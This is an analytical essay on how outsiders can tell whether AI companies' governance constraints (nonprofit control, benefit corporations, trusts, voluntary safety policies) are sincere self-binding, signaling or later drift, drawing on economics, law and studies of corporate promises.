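# Telling sincere self-binding from signaling in the governance of AI developers, 2015–2026

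## Two explanations for a company that limits itself

Companies that build advanced AI systems need a lot of money, and most raise it from investors who expect a return. Between 2015 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each adopted at least one constraint on what they could do to earn that return. A constraint here means a rule, structure or public promise by which a company limits what it may later do. Some constraints are charter clauses with legal force, while others are documents on a website that the company can rewrite when it likes.

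A company might limit itself to bind its own future conduct or to send a signal. Self-binding, also known as precommitment, means adopting a constraint so that one's later self or successors cannot easily abandon a goal. Signaling means adopting a constraint to influence what others believe, whatever its effect on later conduct. One founder might sign a restrictive charter because they fear that future wealth would tempt them, while another might sign it to attract safety-minded engineers and discourage legislators from regulating. Both can sign the same charter, and both will give the same account of their motives.

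In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) recalls a question for graduate students that resembles this puzzle. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. When the song starts, he wants to be freed. The question is how the crew can know which Ulysses to trust. People outside a company face a harder problem, because they cannot assume that even the first Ulysses was sincere. He might have asked to be tied up because crews admire a captain who does. Outsiders have to judge from later conduct: whether the company kept the constraint when doing so put it at a disadvantage, whether it loosened the constraint, who could change it, and how the company advertised it.

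### Self-binding

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished self-binding from ordinary planning. Someone who expects to want a film tonight books a hotel room with a television. Someone else expects to want the film just as much but wishes now not to watch it, and so asks for a room without a television. Schelling (1982) writes in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* that he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. The second guest correctly predicts a preference and acts now to frustrate it.

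Jon Elster, a political theorist, separates the reasons for self-binding from the devices used to do it. *Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter of his second book on the subject, lists the reasons as passion, preference change and time-inconsistency (a plan that looks best today no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out). The devices include removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, and making it available only after a delay. A corporate charter can apply any of the three to a sale of the company, by forbidding it, penalizing it, or requiring a second vote six months after the first.

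Unlike Schelling's hotel guest, a company that binds its later self may be binding other people. The founder in year one worries about the chief executive and investors of year eight, who may be strangers. Many writers had treated political constitutions as self-binding on a large scale, and Elster's early work leaned the same way, but he came to doubt the idea. The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip had objected, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster (2000), in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to that second book, found the remark too stark but closer to the truth than the older view. He points out that Ulysses constrained his rowers as well as himself, by putting wax in their ears.

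A founder who writes a charter that binds future shareholders, but keeps the power to rewrite it, has mostly constrained other people. The charter may still protect the mission, and the founder may have been right to distrust the shareholders. But the charter is weak evidence that the founder was willing to give anything up.

Schelling also observed that one cannot make a legally binding promise to oneself, since the person who receives a promise can always release the person who made it. A dieter who checks into a weight-loss resort cannot have the management hold them there once they ask to leave. Enlisting in the army is more binding, because the army has its own interest in keeping the recruit and the law protects that interest. Likewise, a company's constraint is hard to escape when someone outside its management has both the right to object to a breach and a reason to do so.

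### Signaling

The standard account of signaling comes from the labor market. Employers can see an applicant's schooling but not their productivity. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, argued that schooling can reveal productivity even when it teaches nothing, but only if it is less of a burden for productive applicants than for unproductive ones. If the burden is the same for everyone, applicants facing the same wages make the same choice, and the employer learns nothing.

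In Spence's example, workers in the first of two groups are worth 1 to an employer and workers in the second are worth 2. A quantity *y* of education costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least some threshold *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studies up to the threshold ends with 2 − *y*\*, against 1 for not studying, and so does not study if *y*\* is greater than 1. A more productive worker who studies up to it ends with 2 − *y*\*/2, which is more than 1 as long as *y*\* is less than 2. Only the more productive workers therefore study if the threshold is between 1 and 2, while both groups study if it is below 1 and neither does if it is above 2.

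The example also describes founders if the strictness of a constraint replaces education and public trust replaces wages. A sincere founder gives up less by accepting a limit on profit, because the forbidden profits are worth less to that founder. Outsiders learn nothing from a mild constraint, since both kinds of founder will accept it. Neither kind will accept a very harsh one, because even a sincere founder has to pay for computers and staff. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, describes the same problem in the AI industry: companies can send some signals without changing much of what they do, while signals that require greater sacrifice may be incompatible with competitive success. Rosenstock concludes that stated ethical commitments can signal ethical intent only if they reliably accompany ethical behavior by the companies that make them.

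The timing of a signal's cost also matters. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal that states use to make threats believable, which he called sinking costs and tying hands. A government sinks costs when it mobilizes troops, because the money is spent whatever happens next. It ties its hands when it makes a public threat, because its own citizens will punish it only if it backs down. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has applied the distinction to AI and counts public commitments to test and evaluate models as a way of tying hands.

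Adopting most corporate constraints reveals little about a company's sincerity, because it costs little beyond legal fees. The larger burden comes later, if the company breaks the constraint or has to forgo something to keep it. A founder who expects to amend the charter quietly in five years faces almost no burden. Spence's condition then fails, because the constraint is as easy for an insincere founder to adopt as for a sincere one. The harder a constraint would be to escape, the more its adoption reveals.

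### Where the explanations overlap

Self-binding and signaling will often occur together. A sincere founder still needs to hire people and raise money, and so has reason to want that sincerity noticed. Spence remarked that people who acquire an education need not think of themselves as signaling.

Schelling had earlier studied people who bind themselves in order to influence someone else. In the main example of *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying even $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so a seller who learns of the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet is a real constraint, even though the buyer makes it to influence the seller and not to resist temptation. Schelling also noted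 that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A company's constraint has the same weakness if investors can make a deal with whoever has the power to release the company from it.

A nonprofit's founder cannot pocket the surplus, and so has less to gain from cheating donors, employees or customers after they have committed themselves. In *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs*, the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer (2001) derived conditions under which even a completely self-interested founder would choose nonprofit status for that reason. Selfish motives can therefore produce a constraint that works. Good intentions don't guarantee one, since a well-meaning founder can adopt a constraint that fails the first time it is tested. An outsider can hope to learn whether the company treated the constraint as a limit on its conduct, but not what the founder was thinking.

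### Drift

A company that breaks its own constraint may have adopted it sincerely and become less committed later, so the break does not prove that the company was signaling. This third explanation is drift. Hart and Zingales described a version they named "amoral drift" in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017).

In their account, shareholders care about doing right, but only when they feel responsible for the outcome. A bidder offers a premium for a clean company, planning to recover the money by running it in a dirtier way. Each shareholder owns too little for one decision to sell to have much effect on the bid, so each feels little responsibility and takes the premium. Directors who see this coming can keep their jobs by adopting the dirty strategy first. Many directors also believe they have a legal duty to maximize shareholder value, so the company drifts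 toward that strategy even when no bidder is in sight and even though nobody lied at the start.

Hart and Zingales had widely held public companies in mind, but AI developers have mostly been private, with few dispersed shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) therefore attributes the pressure to "superstakeholders," employees and suppliers of computing power who hold a share of future profits and can also cripple the company by leaving. A charter that weakens shareholders does nothing to limit that pressure. If this account is right, a founder could sincerely and carefully protect the company from its shareholders and still leave it exposed to superstakeholders.

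Drift is a plausible explanation but also a very convenient one, because a company caught loosening a promise can nearly always say that circumstances changed. Founders who sincerely wanted to bind themselves should also have foreseen drift. A hotel guest who truly fears staying up for the late film unplugs the television rather than promising to ignore it. So when a commitment fades, the strength of the original constraint is evidence of whether the founders were sincere. A constraint that took years of pressure to remove fits drift better than one the founders could drop by a simple vote.

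### The legal forms and who can enforce them

*Parchment and Politics*, a *Harvard Law Review* article on constitutions, examines what can hold a group to its commitments as the ropes held Ulysses to the mast. For AI developers, five legal forms could serve this purpose, and they differ considerably in who can enforce them.

In the first arrangement, a nonprofit corporation controls the company that runs the business. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. Donors and the public usually have to persuade the attorney general to act. If the directors agree to relax the constraint, the attorney general may be the only person left with standing to object.

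A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, the directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The form allows directors to put the public benefit ahead of profit but does very little to make them. The company reports on its progress at least every two years, but the Delaware Code requires it to publish that report only if its charter or bylaws do. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares, or for a listed company the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth, under FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 367*. At a private company valued at $100 billion, plaintiffs would need about $2 billion in stock; after a listing, they would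 need $2 million. Shareholders who sue on behalf of an ordinary corporation face no such minimum, according to Open Casebook. Courts also defer to directors who decide carefully and without a conflict of interest.

A purpose trust holds property for a declared purpose instead of for named people. Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue a negligent trustee, but a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so its creator must appoint an enforcer. If the creator fails to, a court will. Enforcement then depends on who holds that role. Shareholders in that role might well sue trustees who damage the company, but they have little reason to sue trustees who approve a profitable and unsafe plan.

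Special share classes separate voting power from ownership. One class may carry ten votes a share, or the right to elect particular directors, and a trust can hold such a class. The holder enforces the arrangement by voting, and can ask a court to set aside an election that ignored the class's rights. Special shares can check the founders when held by people with no financial stake, but when the founders hold the shares themselves, the arrangement constrains only everyone else.

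The last form is the voluntary policy, a document in which a company says what it will and will not do. It comes closest to what Schelling, borrowing the word from the legal scholar Charles Fried, called a vow, which has no legal standing. Investors or a consumer regulator may have a case for deception if the company misdescribes its conduct, but the company can usually avoid this by changing the policy openly. That leaves only the company's reputation to hold it to the policy. In his bargaining essay, Schelling considered a pledge of reputation a potent means of commitment, and sometimes the only one, provided that other people can see both the original position and the final outcome. If a company promises to act on the results of its internal tests but keeps those results to itself, outsiders can see the promise but not whether the company kept it.

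## Four tests and what each explanation predicts

Concern for its reputation is enough to make a company keep a promise only while that reputation is worth more than the business the promise rules out. A small model based on this comparison shows which episodes in a company's history could reveal whether it was sincere.

### When a company keeps a constraint

Suppose a constraint forbids some of the actions open to a company. Let *c* be the profit from the most profitable action minus the profit from the most profitable permitted action. If the constraint permits the most profitable action, *c* is zero and the constraint does not bind. Let *b* be what the company gains in reputation by keeping the constraint, for instance through easier hiring or friendlier legislators. The net cost of keeping the constraint is *c* − *b*. Let *k* be the cost of repealing it, including lawyers, delay, penalties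 and payments to anyone who can block the change.

Keeping the constraint costs a company *c* and earns it *b*, while repealing it costs *k*. A company that cares only about profit therefore keeps the constraint as long as *c* − *b* is no greater than *k*.

For example, a developer might earn $100 million by releasing a model now, or $70 million by first finishing the safety tests that its policy requires, so *c* is $30 million. If a reputation for caution brings in $40 million, even a cynical company will finish the tests. If the reputation brings in only $20 million, finishing them has a net cost of $10 million. A cynical company will then drop the policy if it can do so by editing a web page, but will keep it if repeal would cost $15 million.

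A self-binding company also places some value *m* on the goal itself, so it keeps the constraint as long as *c* − *b* is no greater than *k* + *m*. It will sometimes accept a net cost even when repeal is easy. Founders who fear that *m* will shrink, or that their successors will never share it, have a reason to set *k* high at the start, so that the constraint can survive even if *m* falls to zero. For a founder who is only signaling, a high *k* just removes a future option, so it is worth accepting only as far as the audience insists.

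While *b* exceeds *c*, sincere and insincere companies both keep the constraint, so even ten years of compliance is not evidence of motive. Only episodes in which *c* exceeds *b* can distinguish the two explanations, and a high *k* makes even those harder to interpret. If a company keeps the constraint in such an episode because it can't escape, its compliance shows that the constraint works, but any credit for sincerity belongs to whoever made escape so hard.

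Political scientists have met the same problem with treaties. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise to avoid certain currency practices. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes work by Jana von Stein, who modeled which countries chose to accept the article. Von Stein found that it screened out countries that would have struggled to comply and did not further restrain the rest. A company can build an equally good record of compliance by promising not to do something it never wanted to do.

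Corporate rules can also attract people with little to give up. In *Corporate Governance as a Commitment and Signalling Device*, Baglioni (2007) modeled controlling shareholders who can extract private benefits from a company and who may adopt a rule limiting this. Those with very little to extract adopt the rule as a signal, those with a great deal to extract adopt it as a commitment, and those in between do not adopt it. Because the signalers in this model have the least temptation, a finding that a company was signaling does not by itself show bad faith.

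### Why outsiders have to see the cost of repeal

Founders who make repeal difficult get credit for it only if other people can tell. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, derives this result for a borrower who promises an investor a rate of interest. If the borrower defaults, a court seizes their endowment and gives it to the investor. A borrower with a larger endowment loses more by defaulting, so the endowment corresponds to *k*.

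When the investor can see the endowment, a borrower with 0.75 can credibly promise 50% interest under Li's formulas, while a borrower with 0.24 can promise only 20%. The investor lends more at the higher rate, and the better-endowed borrower gains 0.25, compared with 0.16 for the poorer one. When endowments are hidden, the poorer borrower could copy a generous offer, attract the larger loan and then default, so a generous offer no longer shows that the borrower is well endowed. Li shows that, under a standard restriction on what the investor may infer from unexpected offers, both borrowers then gain only the 0.16 that the poorer one would get if endowments were visible.

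Disclosure therefore helps only if it rules out the worst case. If a company publishes a summary of a trust agreement but leaves out the clause on amendments, careful readers should assume the weakest clause that fits the summary. A company with a strong clause and an interest in being believed would have published it, so the omission suggests either that the clause is weak or that the company did not adopt it for show. Real audiences are less careful than Li's investor, and an insincere company may benefit considerably from a vague summary.

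### Four kinds of cost

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) points out that Fearon's distinction between sinking costs and tying hands combines two separate questions: whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether its size depends on the sender's later actions. Combining the answers gives four types of cost, two of them new. *Decoding Intentions* (CSET, 2023) applies all four to AI, with the examples below.

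| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the start | No | Large investments in facilities for testing models |
| Installment | Over time | No | Accounting tools that track the use of AI chips in data centers |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: only a sender who breaks the promise pays | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
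| Reducible | At the start | Yes: the right conduct offsets part of it | Investments in models whose workings people can interpret |

The four differ in how well they expose an insincere sender. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In their analysis, sunk costs are poor evidence of sincerity because a government that secretly plans to exploit its advantage has even more to gain from being trusted in the meantime than an honest one, and will accept the same costs. Installment costs fail for the same reason. In the company model, neither kind of cost affects the comparison between *c* − *b* and *k*. For example, the $50 million a developer has already spent on a safety laboratory is gone whether or not it keeps its promises next year.

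Tying hands does affect that comparison, because breaking the promise then brings a penalty. But the penalty has to exceed what the sender could gain by breaking the promise, and Patell and Guest warn that this gain may grow enormously as AI improves. They call this the power shift problem. Companies face a version of it too. A $10 million penalty that looked severe to a company's founders will look trivial once the company earns billions.

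Patell and Guest consider reducible costs more promising, although governments have little experience with them. They suggest escrow, in which a country hands over assets and gets them back only if it honors its commitment. A company could likewise place shares with an independent foundation and forfeit them if it abandoned a constraint.

Power shifts also limit what early good behavior can show. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a weak but rising state has to cooperate with stronger ones whatever its intentions, and that a hostile one has strong reason to hide its aims until it is stronger. A young AI company may be in a similar position. It needs scarce researchers and patient donors, and it may keep its promises to avoid losing their support. How it treats those promises after it becomes rich is better evidence of its intentions.

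Quek also tested how people react to the four types. In 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a fictional country that threatened war over a piece of territory, then rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. The signal cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly." With sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, a cost of 10 made the threat more credible than a cost of 0, but a cost of 2 did not. Reducible costs increased credibility even at 2. The experiment measured belief rather than sincerity, and threats of war differ greatly from corporate charters. But if employees and investors respond similarly, a mildly inconvenient pledge will often win a company no more trust than one that costs nothing.

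### The questions and the predictions

The same four questions apply to every constraint:

1. Did the company ever keep the constraint at a positive net cost?
2. Did anyone weaken or remove it once it began to bind?
3. Who could change it, by what vote, and did they stand to gain?
4. Did the company's public claims match the legal text and its later changes?

Self-binding, signaling and drift suggest different answers.

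| Test | Self-binding | Signaling | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | The company sometimes accepts a positive net cost, even when it could repeal the constraint cheaply | The company accepts a positive net cost only when repeal would cost more | The company accepts a positive net cost in early years and refuses a similar one later |
| Loosening | The constraint survives when it binds, or the company replaces it with something equally strict | The company loosens the constraint when the net cost first turns positive, or shortly before | The company loosens the constraint after a period of keeping it at a net cost, often under new leaders or investors |
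| Amendment | A change needs the consent of people who would not profit from it | People who would profit can make the change themselves, at little cost | The founders made change difficult, and later leaders wore the protection down |
| Marketing | Public claims mention the exceptions, and the company announces changes as plainly as it announced the promise | Public claims go beyond the legal text, and the company plays down changes | Public claims fit the text at first and stay the same while the text weakens |

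These are tendencies, and a real company can depart from any of them for innocent reasons.

### The cost test

An estimate of net cost starts with *c*. Evidence for *c* may come from the reported earnings of a competitor that took the business the company declined, or from the company's own forecast if it came out in court. The estimate should use what managers knew when they decided. If they expected a contract to be profitable and turned it down, they made a sacrifice, even if the contract later proved worthless.

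Reputation is harder to value. Suppose a company turns down a $50 million sale, announces this in a press release, and then gains $60 million in new business from admiring customers. If its managers expected that response, they expected to come out $10 million ahead, and a signaler would have done the same. If they expected only $10 million in new business, they were willing to lose $40 million. Outsiders see the same $60 million either way. Board papers or emails written before the announcement could settle the question. Secrecy could also settle it, because if the company told nobody about the refusal and it came to light years later in a lawsuit, the company probably didn't refuse for the publicity.

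The company may also have acted for some other reason. According to Yoder, observers often can't tell which of a government's interests leads it to cooperate, and a hostile government will encourage the flattering interpretation. A developer that delays a product because it lacks chips can say that its safety policy required the delay. Engineering records would show whether the product was ready to ship and only the policy held it back.

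A company that has never given anything up for its constraint has not failed the cost test. Yoder notes that an honest sender can send a credible signal without losing anything, because it never meant to do the forbidden thing. When *c* has never exceeded *b*, the test has no result, and that should not count for or against the company.

A sacrifice under a high *k* needs the same care. If managers complied only after trying and failing to repeal the constraint, their compliance is evidence of how well the lawyers drafted it. Compliance is evidence about the managers themselves when they could easily have repealed the constraint and chose not to.

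### The loosening test

If a company ignored a constraint for years and then rewrote it in the month when it first blocked a profitable deal, signaling is an obvious explanation, but the company may also have been fixing a bad rule. For example, a safety policy might require a test that measures nothing useful, and it would be sensible to drop it. Such a fault may become obvious only when someone has to apply the rule, so an honest company may rewrite it at the same moment a dishonest one would want to escape it.

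The company's other changes to the policy can help show whether it was fixing a mistake or escaping a constraint. A company fixing a mistake should want to replace the useless test with a better one, or tighten another requirement to make up for the loss. It might also remove faulty requirements that were no burden to it. A company that removes only the clauses blocking a pending deal looks worse. Dated records help too, because a complaint an engineer wrote a year before the deal is more persuasive than one a lawyer wrote the week after.

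Some flexibility may even be part of a sincere design. Martin considers why governments rarely give international institutions enough power to prevent every breach. This is probably because the benefits of cooperation fluctuate. If they fall sharply while the punishment for a breach stays severe, members may leave altogether. An escape clause in a company's policy could likewise keep the policy from being repealed outright. The clause is more believable if the founders wrote the conditions for using it in advance and someone outside management decides whether the company has met them.

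Telling signaling from drift requires a longer history. A drifting company should first have kept the constraint at a positive net cost and then stopped, perhaps after a change of leadership or under the kind of pressure from employees and suppliers that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes. Loosening the constraint late is not enough to show drift. If *c* stayed near zero for seven years and rose in the eighth, a company that loosened the constraint that year may look like a drifter only because its commitment had not been tested before.

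Patell and Guest show that drift, which they call type shift, matters even to an observer who is certain that a promise was sincere. In their model, a rival holds back from a preventive war only if the probability that a restrained government turns aggressive is no greater than the loss from fighting divided by the loss from exploitation. If those losses are 10 and 100, the rival tolerates a probability of up to 10%. A legislature deciding whether to leave a developer unregulated could reason the same way. If society would lose 10 from regulation and 100 from a broken safety promise, a promise with a one-in-five chance of fading is too weak to rely on, even if the developer made it sincerely.

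Companies can also weaken a constraint without changing its wording. For example, a board can keep a ban on "harmful" uses but interpret "harmful" more narrowly. The loosening test therefore has to cover changes of interpretation, which leave less evidence than amendments do.

### The amendment test

Outsiders who can read the documents can apply the amendment test on the day a company adopts a constraint, but they need a history to apply the other three. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita explains most clearly what to look for. He argues that insulating boards from investors, as AI developers have done to try to protect their missions, leaves the main problem unsolved, because somebody still has to keep the insulated board from straying.

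Tallarita argues that a detailed contract cannot make a developer's commitment credible. It might prohibit transactions such as selling assets to a for-profit firm or granting executives stock options, but it could not specify which chief executive to hire or how to weigh safety against revenue in an unforeseen case. A company bound by such detailed rules also could not compete at the frontier. The board will therefore keep wide discretion. Because outsiders cannot easily judge the character of board members, a developer that wants to be believed has to give outsiders "actionable powers and strong incentives" to enforce its commitment.

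Tallarita compares this to the separation of powers, where the ambitions of one office-holder check those of another. Companies already use this method to pursue profit, by tying outsiders' pay to how well the company does. Tallarita calls doing the same for AI safety a very difficult challenge, "perhaps insoluble even." In the meantime, developers could at least disclose as much as public companies do about their ownership, executive pay, charters and major contracts.

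In the model, outside enforcement raises *k* most reliably when the enforcers would lose something by agreeing to a repeal. A trustee whom the chief executive can replace adds little to *k*. A rival with standing to sue might add a great deal, although it may care more about hurting the company than about protecting its mission.

Sincere founders can still have good reasons to keep the power to amend a rule, since they may have written it badly or may worry about the people enforcing it. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, criticize OpenAI and Anthropic for taking investors' money and then letting self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to sacrifice. They think the danger of installing such guardians can explain why Anthropic lets a supermajority of investors remove its guardians. On their account, a removal power protects the company from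 guardians who turn out badly, and need not mean that the founders planned to escape their own rule.

The terms of the amendment power determine how easily the founders could abuse it. Requiring a year's public notice before an amendment takes effect lets the founders correct mistakes but makes it hard for them to rescue a deal that closes next month. Drafts and negotiating records may also show who wanted the power. If investors demanded it as a condition of funding and the founders resisted, it is weaker evidence of the founders' intentions than if they had added it themselves.

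A constraint that is hard to amend can also serve managers who want to keep their jobs. Many studies have concluded that protecting directors from removal entrenches them and reduces the firm's value. Cremers, Masconale and Sepe (2016), in *Commitment and Entrenchment in Corporate Governance*, dispute this with data from 1978 to 2008 and emphasize protections that need shareholders' approval. For an AI developer, a useful check is whether anyone can still dismiss the people who control the company. If the arrangement makes both the mission and the chief executive permanent, entrenchment is also a plausible motive.

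### The marketing test

Publicity alone proves very little. Sincere companies advertise their constraints too, if only because a promise nobody has heard of cannot bind them. The marketing test checks whether there is a gap between what a company says in public and what its documents require, and how the company behaves when those documents change.

*Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of how ratings agencies assess companies' environmental conduct, separates costly signals from costless ones. Decommissioning a coal boiler is expensive and inspectors can verify it, whereas publishing a net-zero pledge costs almost nothing, whatever the company then emits. An AI developer's statement that it puts safety first resembles the pledge. A published charter clause with a named enforcer is closer to decommissioning the boiler, since a reader can at least check that the clause exists and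 a court can apply it.

Publicity can mislead without containing a false statement. Rosenstock observes that technology companies can stress a product's good result on one measure and omit its poor result on a related one. In the same way, a company can truthfully advertise that an independent body appoints its directors without mentioning that shareholders can abolish the body. Rosenstock also warns against treating every misleading signal as a lie. Employees who write a statement of principles may describe their own intentions honestly but have no power over what the company does.

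Comparing what a company tells different audiences can help. It may tell the public that a constraint is permanent and tell investors, in an offering document, that the board can change it at any time. The offering document is usually the better guide, because investors can sue over misstatements in it. How long a company takes to correct outdated claims also matters. If it updates a recruitment page a week after weakening a rule, the delay could be an oversight. If the old wording is still attracting applicants two years later, someone has probably noticed and left it there.

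All four tests will lose some value as companies learn about them. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming for it. If journalists begin to praise developers for turning down contracts, developers will find contracts they lose little by refusing. Evidence from before anyone judged developers this way therefore deserves more weight.

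### Combining the results

Bayes' rule shows how much a single result should change an observer's belief. The numbers in this example are illustrative; nobody has measured them for AI developers. Suppose 200 companies have adopted similar constraints, 100 of them self-binding and 100 signaling, so the prior odds are even. Each self-binding company has a 0.3 probability of loosening its constraint within ten years, because even sincere companies make mistakes and face emergencies. Each signaling company has a 0.8 probability of doing so.

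On average, 30 of the self-binding companies and 80 of the signaling companies will loosen their constraints. An observer who learns only that a company loosened its constraint should put the probability of self-binding at 30 in 110, or about 27%. Loosening is strong evidence of signaling but far from conclusive. The final probability also depends on the observer's starting point, and one who began 80% confident of self-binding would end at 60%.

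If we also include 100 companies that drifted, meaning they were sincere at first and became less committed later, and 70 of them loosen, the total that loosened rises to 180. Of those, about 17% were self-binding throughout, 44% were signaling and 39% drifted. Loosening therefore counts heavily against lasting self-binding but barely distinguishes signaling from drift, which requires the earlier history.

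In the original group of 200, 70 self-binding companies and 20 signaling ones did not loosen their constraints. A company that kept its constraint therefore has a 78% probability of being self-binding, but only if keeping it was a net disadvantage at some point in those ten years. Otherwise, neither kind of company had a reason to loosen, and keeping the constraint should not change the odds that a company is self-binding.

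An observer might run all four tests and multiply the results together. Suppose the observer also learns that insiders alone could amend the constraint, which is true of 40% of self-binding companies and 80% of signaling ones. Multiplying 30 by 0.4 and 80 by 0.8 leaves 12 self-binding companies and 64 signaling ones, so the probability of self-binding drops from 27% to 16%.

This calculation is wrong because the two findings are connected. Companies whose insiders can amend a constraint are much more likely to loosen it, so nearly all the companies that have loosened one will have insiders with that power. If the share is 90% for self-binding companies and 95% for signaling ones, the observer should compare 27 self-binding companies with 76 signaling ones, which gives a 26% probability of self-binding. Learning who had the power to amend the constraint changes the estimate by only one percentage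 point, because the loosening already made it likely that insiders had it.

Other pairs of tests overlap in the same way. A company that repeals a constraint to win a contract has refused to pay a net cost and loosened a binding rule in a single decision. If it also leaves the old promise on its website, that one episode can produce three bad results. A funding crisis may lead a company to weaken several constraints in the same month, and an observer who counted each as a separate failure would exaggerate the evidence of insincerity. A founder's private letter from years earlier, or a costly refusal that the company never publicized, can add more evidence than another bad result from the same episode.

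## What studies of corporate promises have found

Researchers have counted how often companies of all kinds do what they announced, but no study has measured the loosening rates that the Bayes calculation requires. Most of the evidence comes from large American companies, whose promises concerned executive pay, share buybacks, the treatment of employees and carbon emissions. A promise to buy back shares is very different from an AI developer's charter, but the counts show how companies behave when a promise is easy to abandon and few people check on it.

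### Plans that companies announced and did not use

In the 1980s, pension funds and other large investors pressed American companies to tie executives' pay to results. Many boards responded by adopting long-term incentive plans, which give executives shares or cash only if the company meets profit goals over three to six years. Chief executives have reason to dislike these plans because they make pay less certain. But a plan has no effect on their pay until the board makes awards under it.

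Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, followed 408 companies and found 197 new executive incentive plans between 1985 and 1991. In 102 cases (52%), the company made no awards under the plan, either at adoption or in the years that followed. Over the two days ending when the company mailed the news to shareholders, share prices rose 1.85% more than the market's movements would have predicted at companies that used their plans and 2.13% more at companies that did not, a difference too small to be meaningful. Investors rewarded the announcement, and the gains had not disappeared more than a year later.

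How a company explained its plan mattered more than whether it made awards under it. Among the unused plans, the gain was 2.83% when the company said the plan would align executives' interests with shareholders' and 1.37% when it did not. Companies that had recently adopted a plan, used or unused, were also less likely to split the jobs of chief executive and board chair between two people, a reform that large investors strongly wanted. An empty promise could therefore earn a company some goodwill and reduce the pressure for a stronger promise.

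In terms of the model, these companies received *b* without incurring *c*. The study cannot show that any board intended this from the start. Oddly, companies normally announced the first awards in the same mailing as the plan, so an investor who read to the end could have seen that these companies had announced none.

Companies can also authorize share buybacks without carrying them out. A buyback returns cash to shareholders that managers might otherwise spend on expansion, but a board's authorization to buy a certain number of shares does not oblige the company to buy any. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied 412 companies that adopted 544 buyback programs between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. In an average year, a company with a program bought only 9% of the shares available under it. At that rate, it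 would buy well under half of them in five years.

Companies bought back less stock when the chief executive had more power over the board, for example by having chosen many of its members. They also bought back less when their directors sat on other boards that had left buybacks unfinished, which suggests that directors learn from one another what a company can get away with. The effects were small. A typical increase in the chief executive's power lowered yearly purchases by about 0.4 percentage points, from an average of 9%.

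A company might also have stopped buying back shares because of a price war, a lawsuit or an unexpected research project. Westphal and Zajac reply that such events should affect companies at random, so they cannot explain why companies with powerful chief executives made fewer purchases. That is a good answer about the difference between companies, but it does not explain why average purchases were low. Some boards probably authorized more shares than they expected to buy, just to have the option.

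In a study of more than 7,600 programs announced between 1980 and 2000, companies showing signs of financial distress were less likely to follow through, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. Some may have wanted a quick boost to their share price, while others may have run out of cash.

Until 2004, American companies did not have to disclose whether they were buying back their own shares. Then the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, began to require quarterly figures. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) tracks the 365 buyback programs announced that year and finds that companies became more likely to complete their programs. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as companies having more cash in 2004. Still, the result fits Schelling's condition for a pledge of reputation,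 since investors could now see whether companies kept their promises.

### Public claims and company documents

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation. The 181 chief executives who signed it committed to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Several newspapers treated this as a turning point for American business. Tallarita and another legal scholar, Lucian Bebchuk, suspected that the statement was public relations, and looked for evidence in how the companies handled it.

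Chief executives normally consult their boards before a major decision, but *'Stakeholder' Talk Proves Empty Again* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2021) reports that those who signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement had not. The State Financial Officers Foundation (2024), which opposes the statement, puts the count at 47 of the 48 companies that disclosed the information. Those 48 are only about a quarter of the signatories, and the others may have behaved differently, although a company with board approval would have had every reason to mention it.

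In a larger study, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) relied on company documents rather than survey responses. They collected more than 600 from the 128 American public companies that had signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose. They focused particularly on governance guidelines, which boards typically approve and which usually specify whose interests directors serve. In the two years after the statement, 105 of the companies updated their guidelines. Only nine changed the language about the company's purpose, and 57 kept wording that told directors to serve shareholders and mentioned nobody else. When Apple updated its guidelines on the statement's first anniversary, it kept a sentence about the long-term interests of shareholders.

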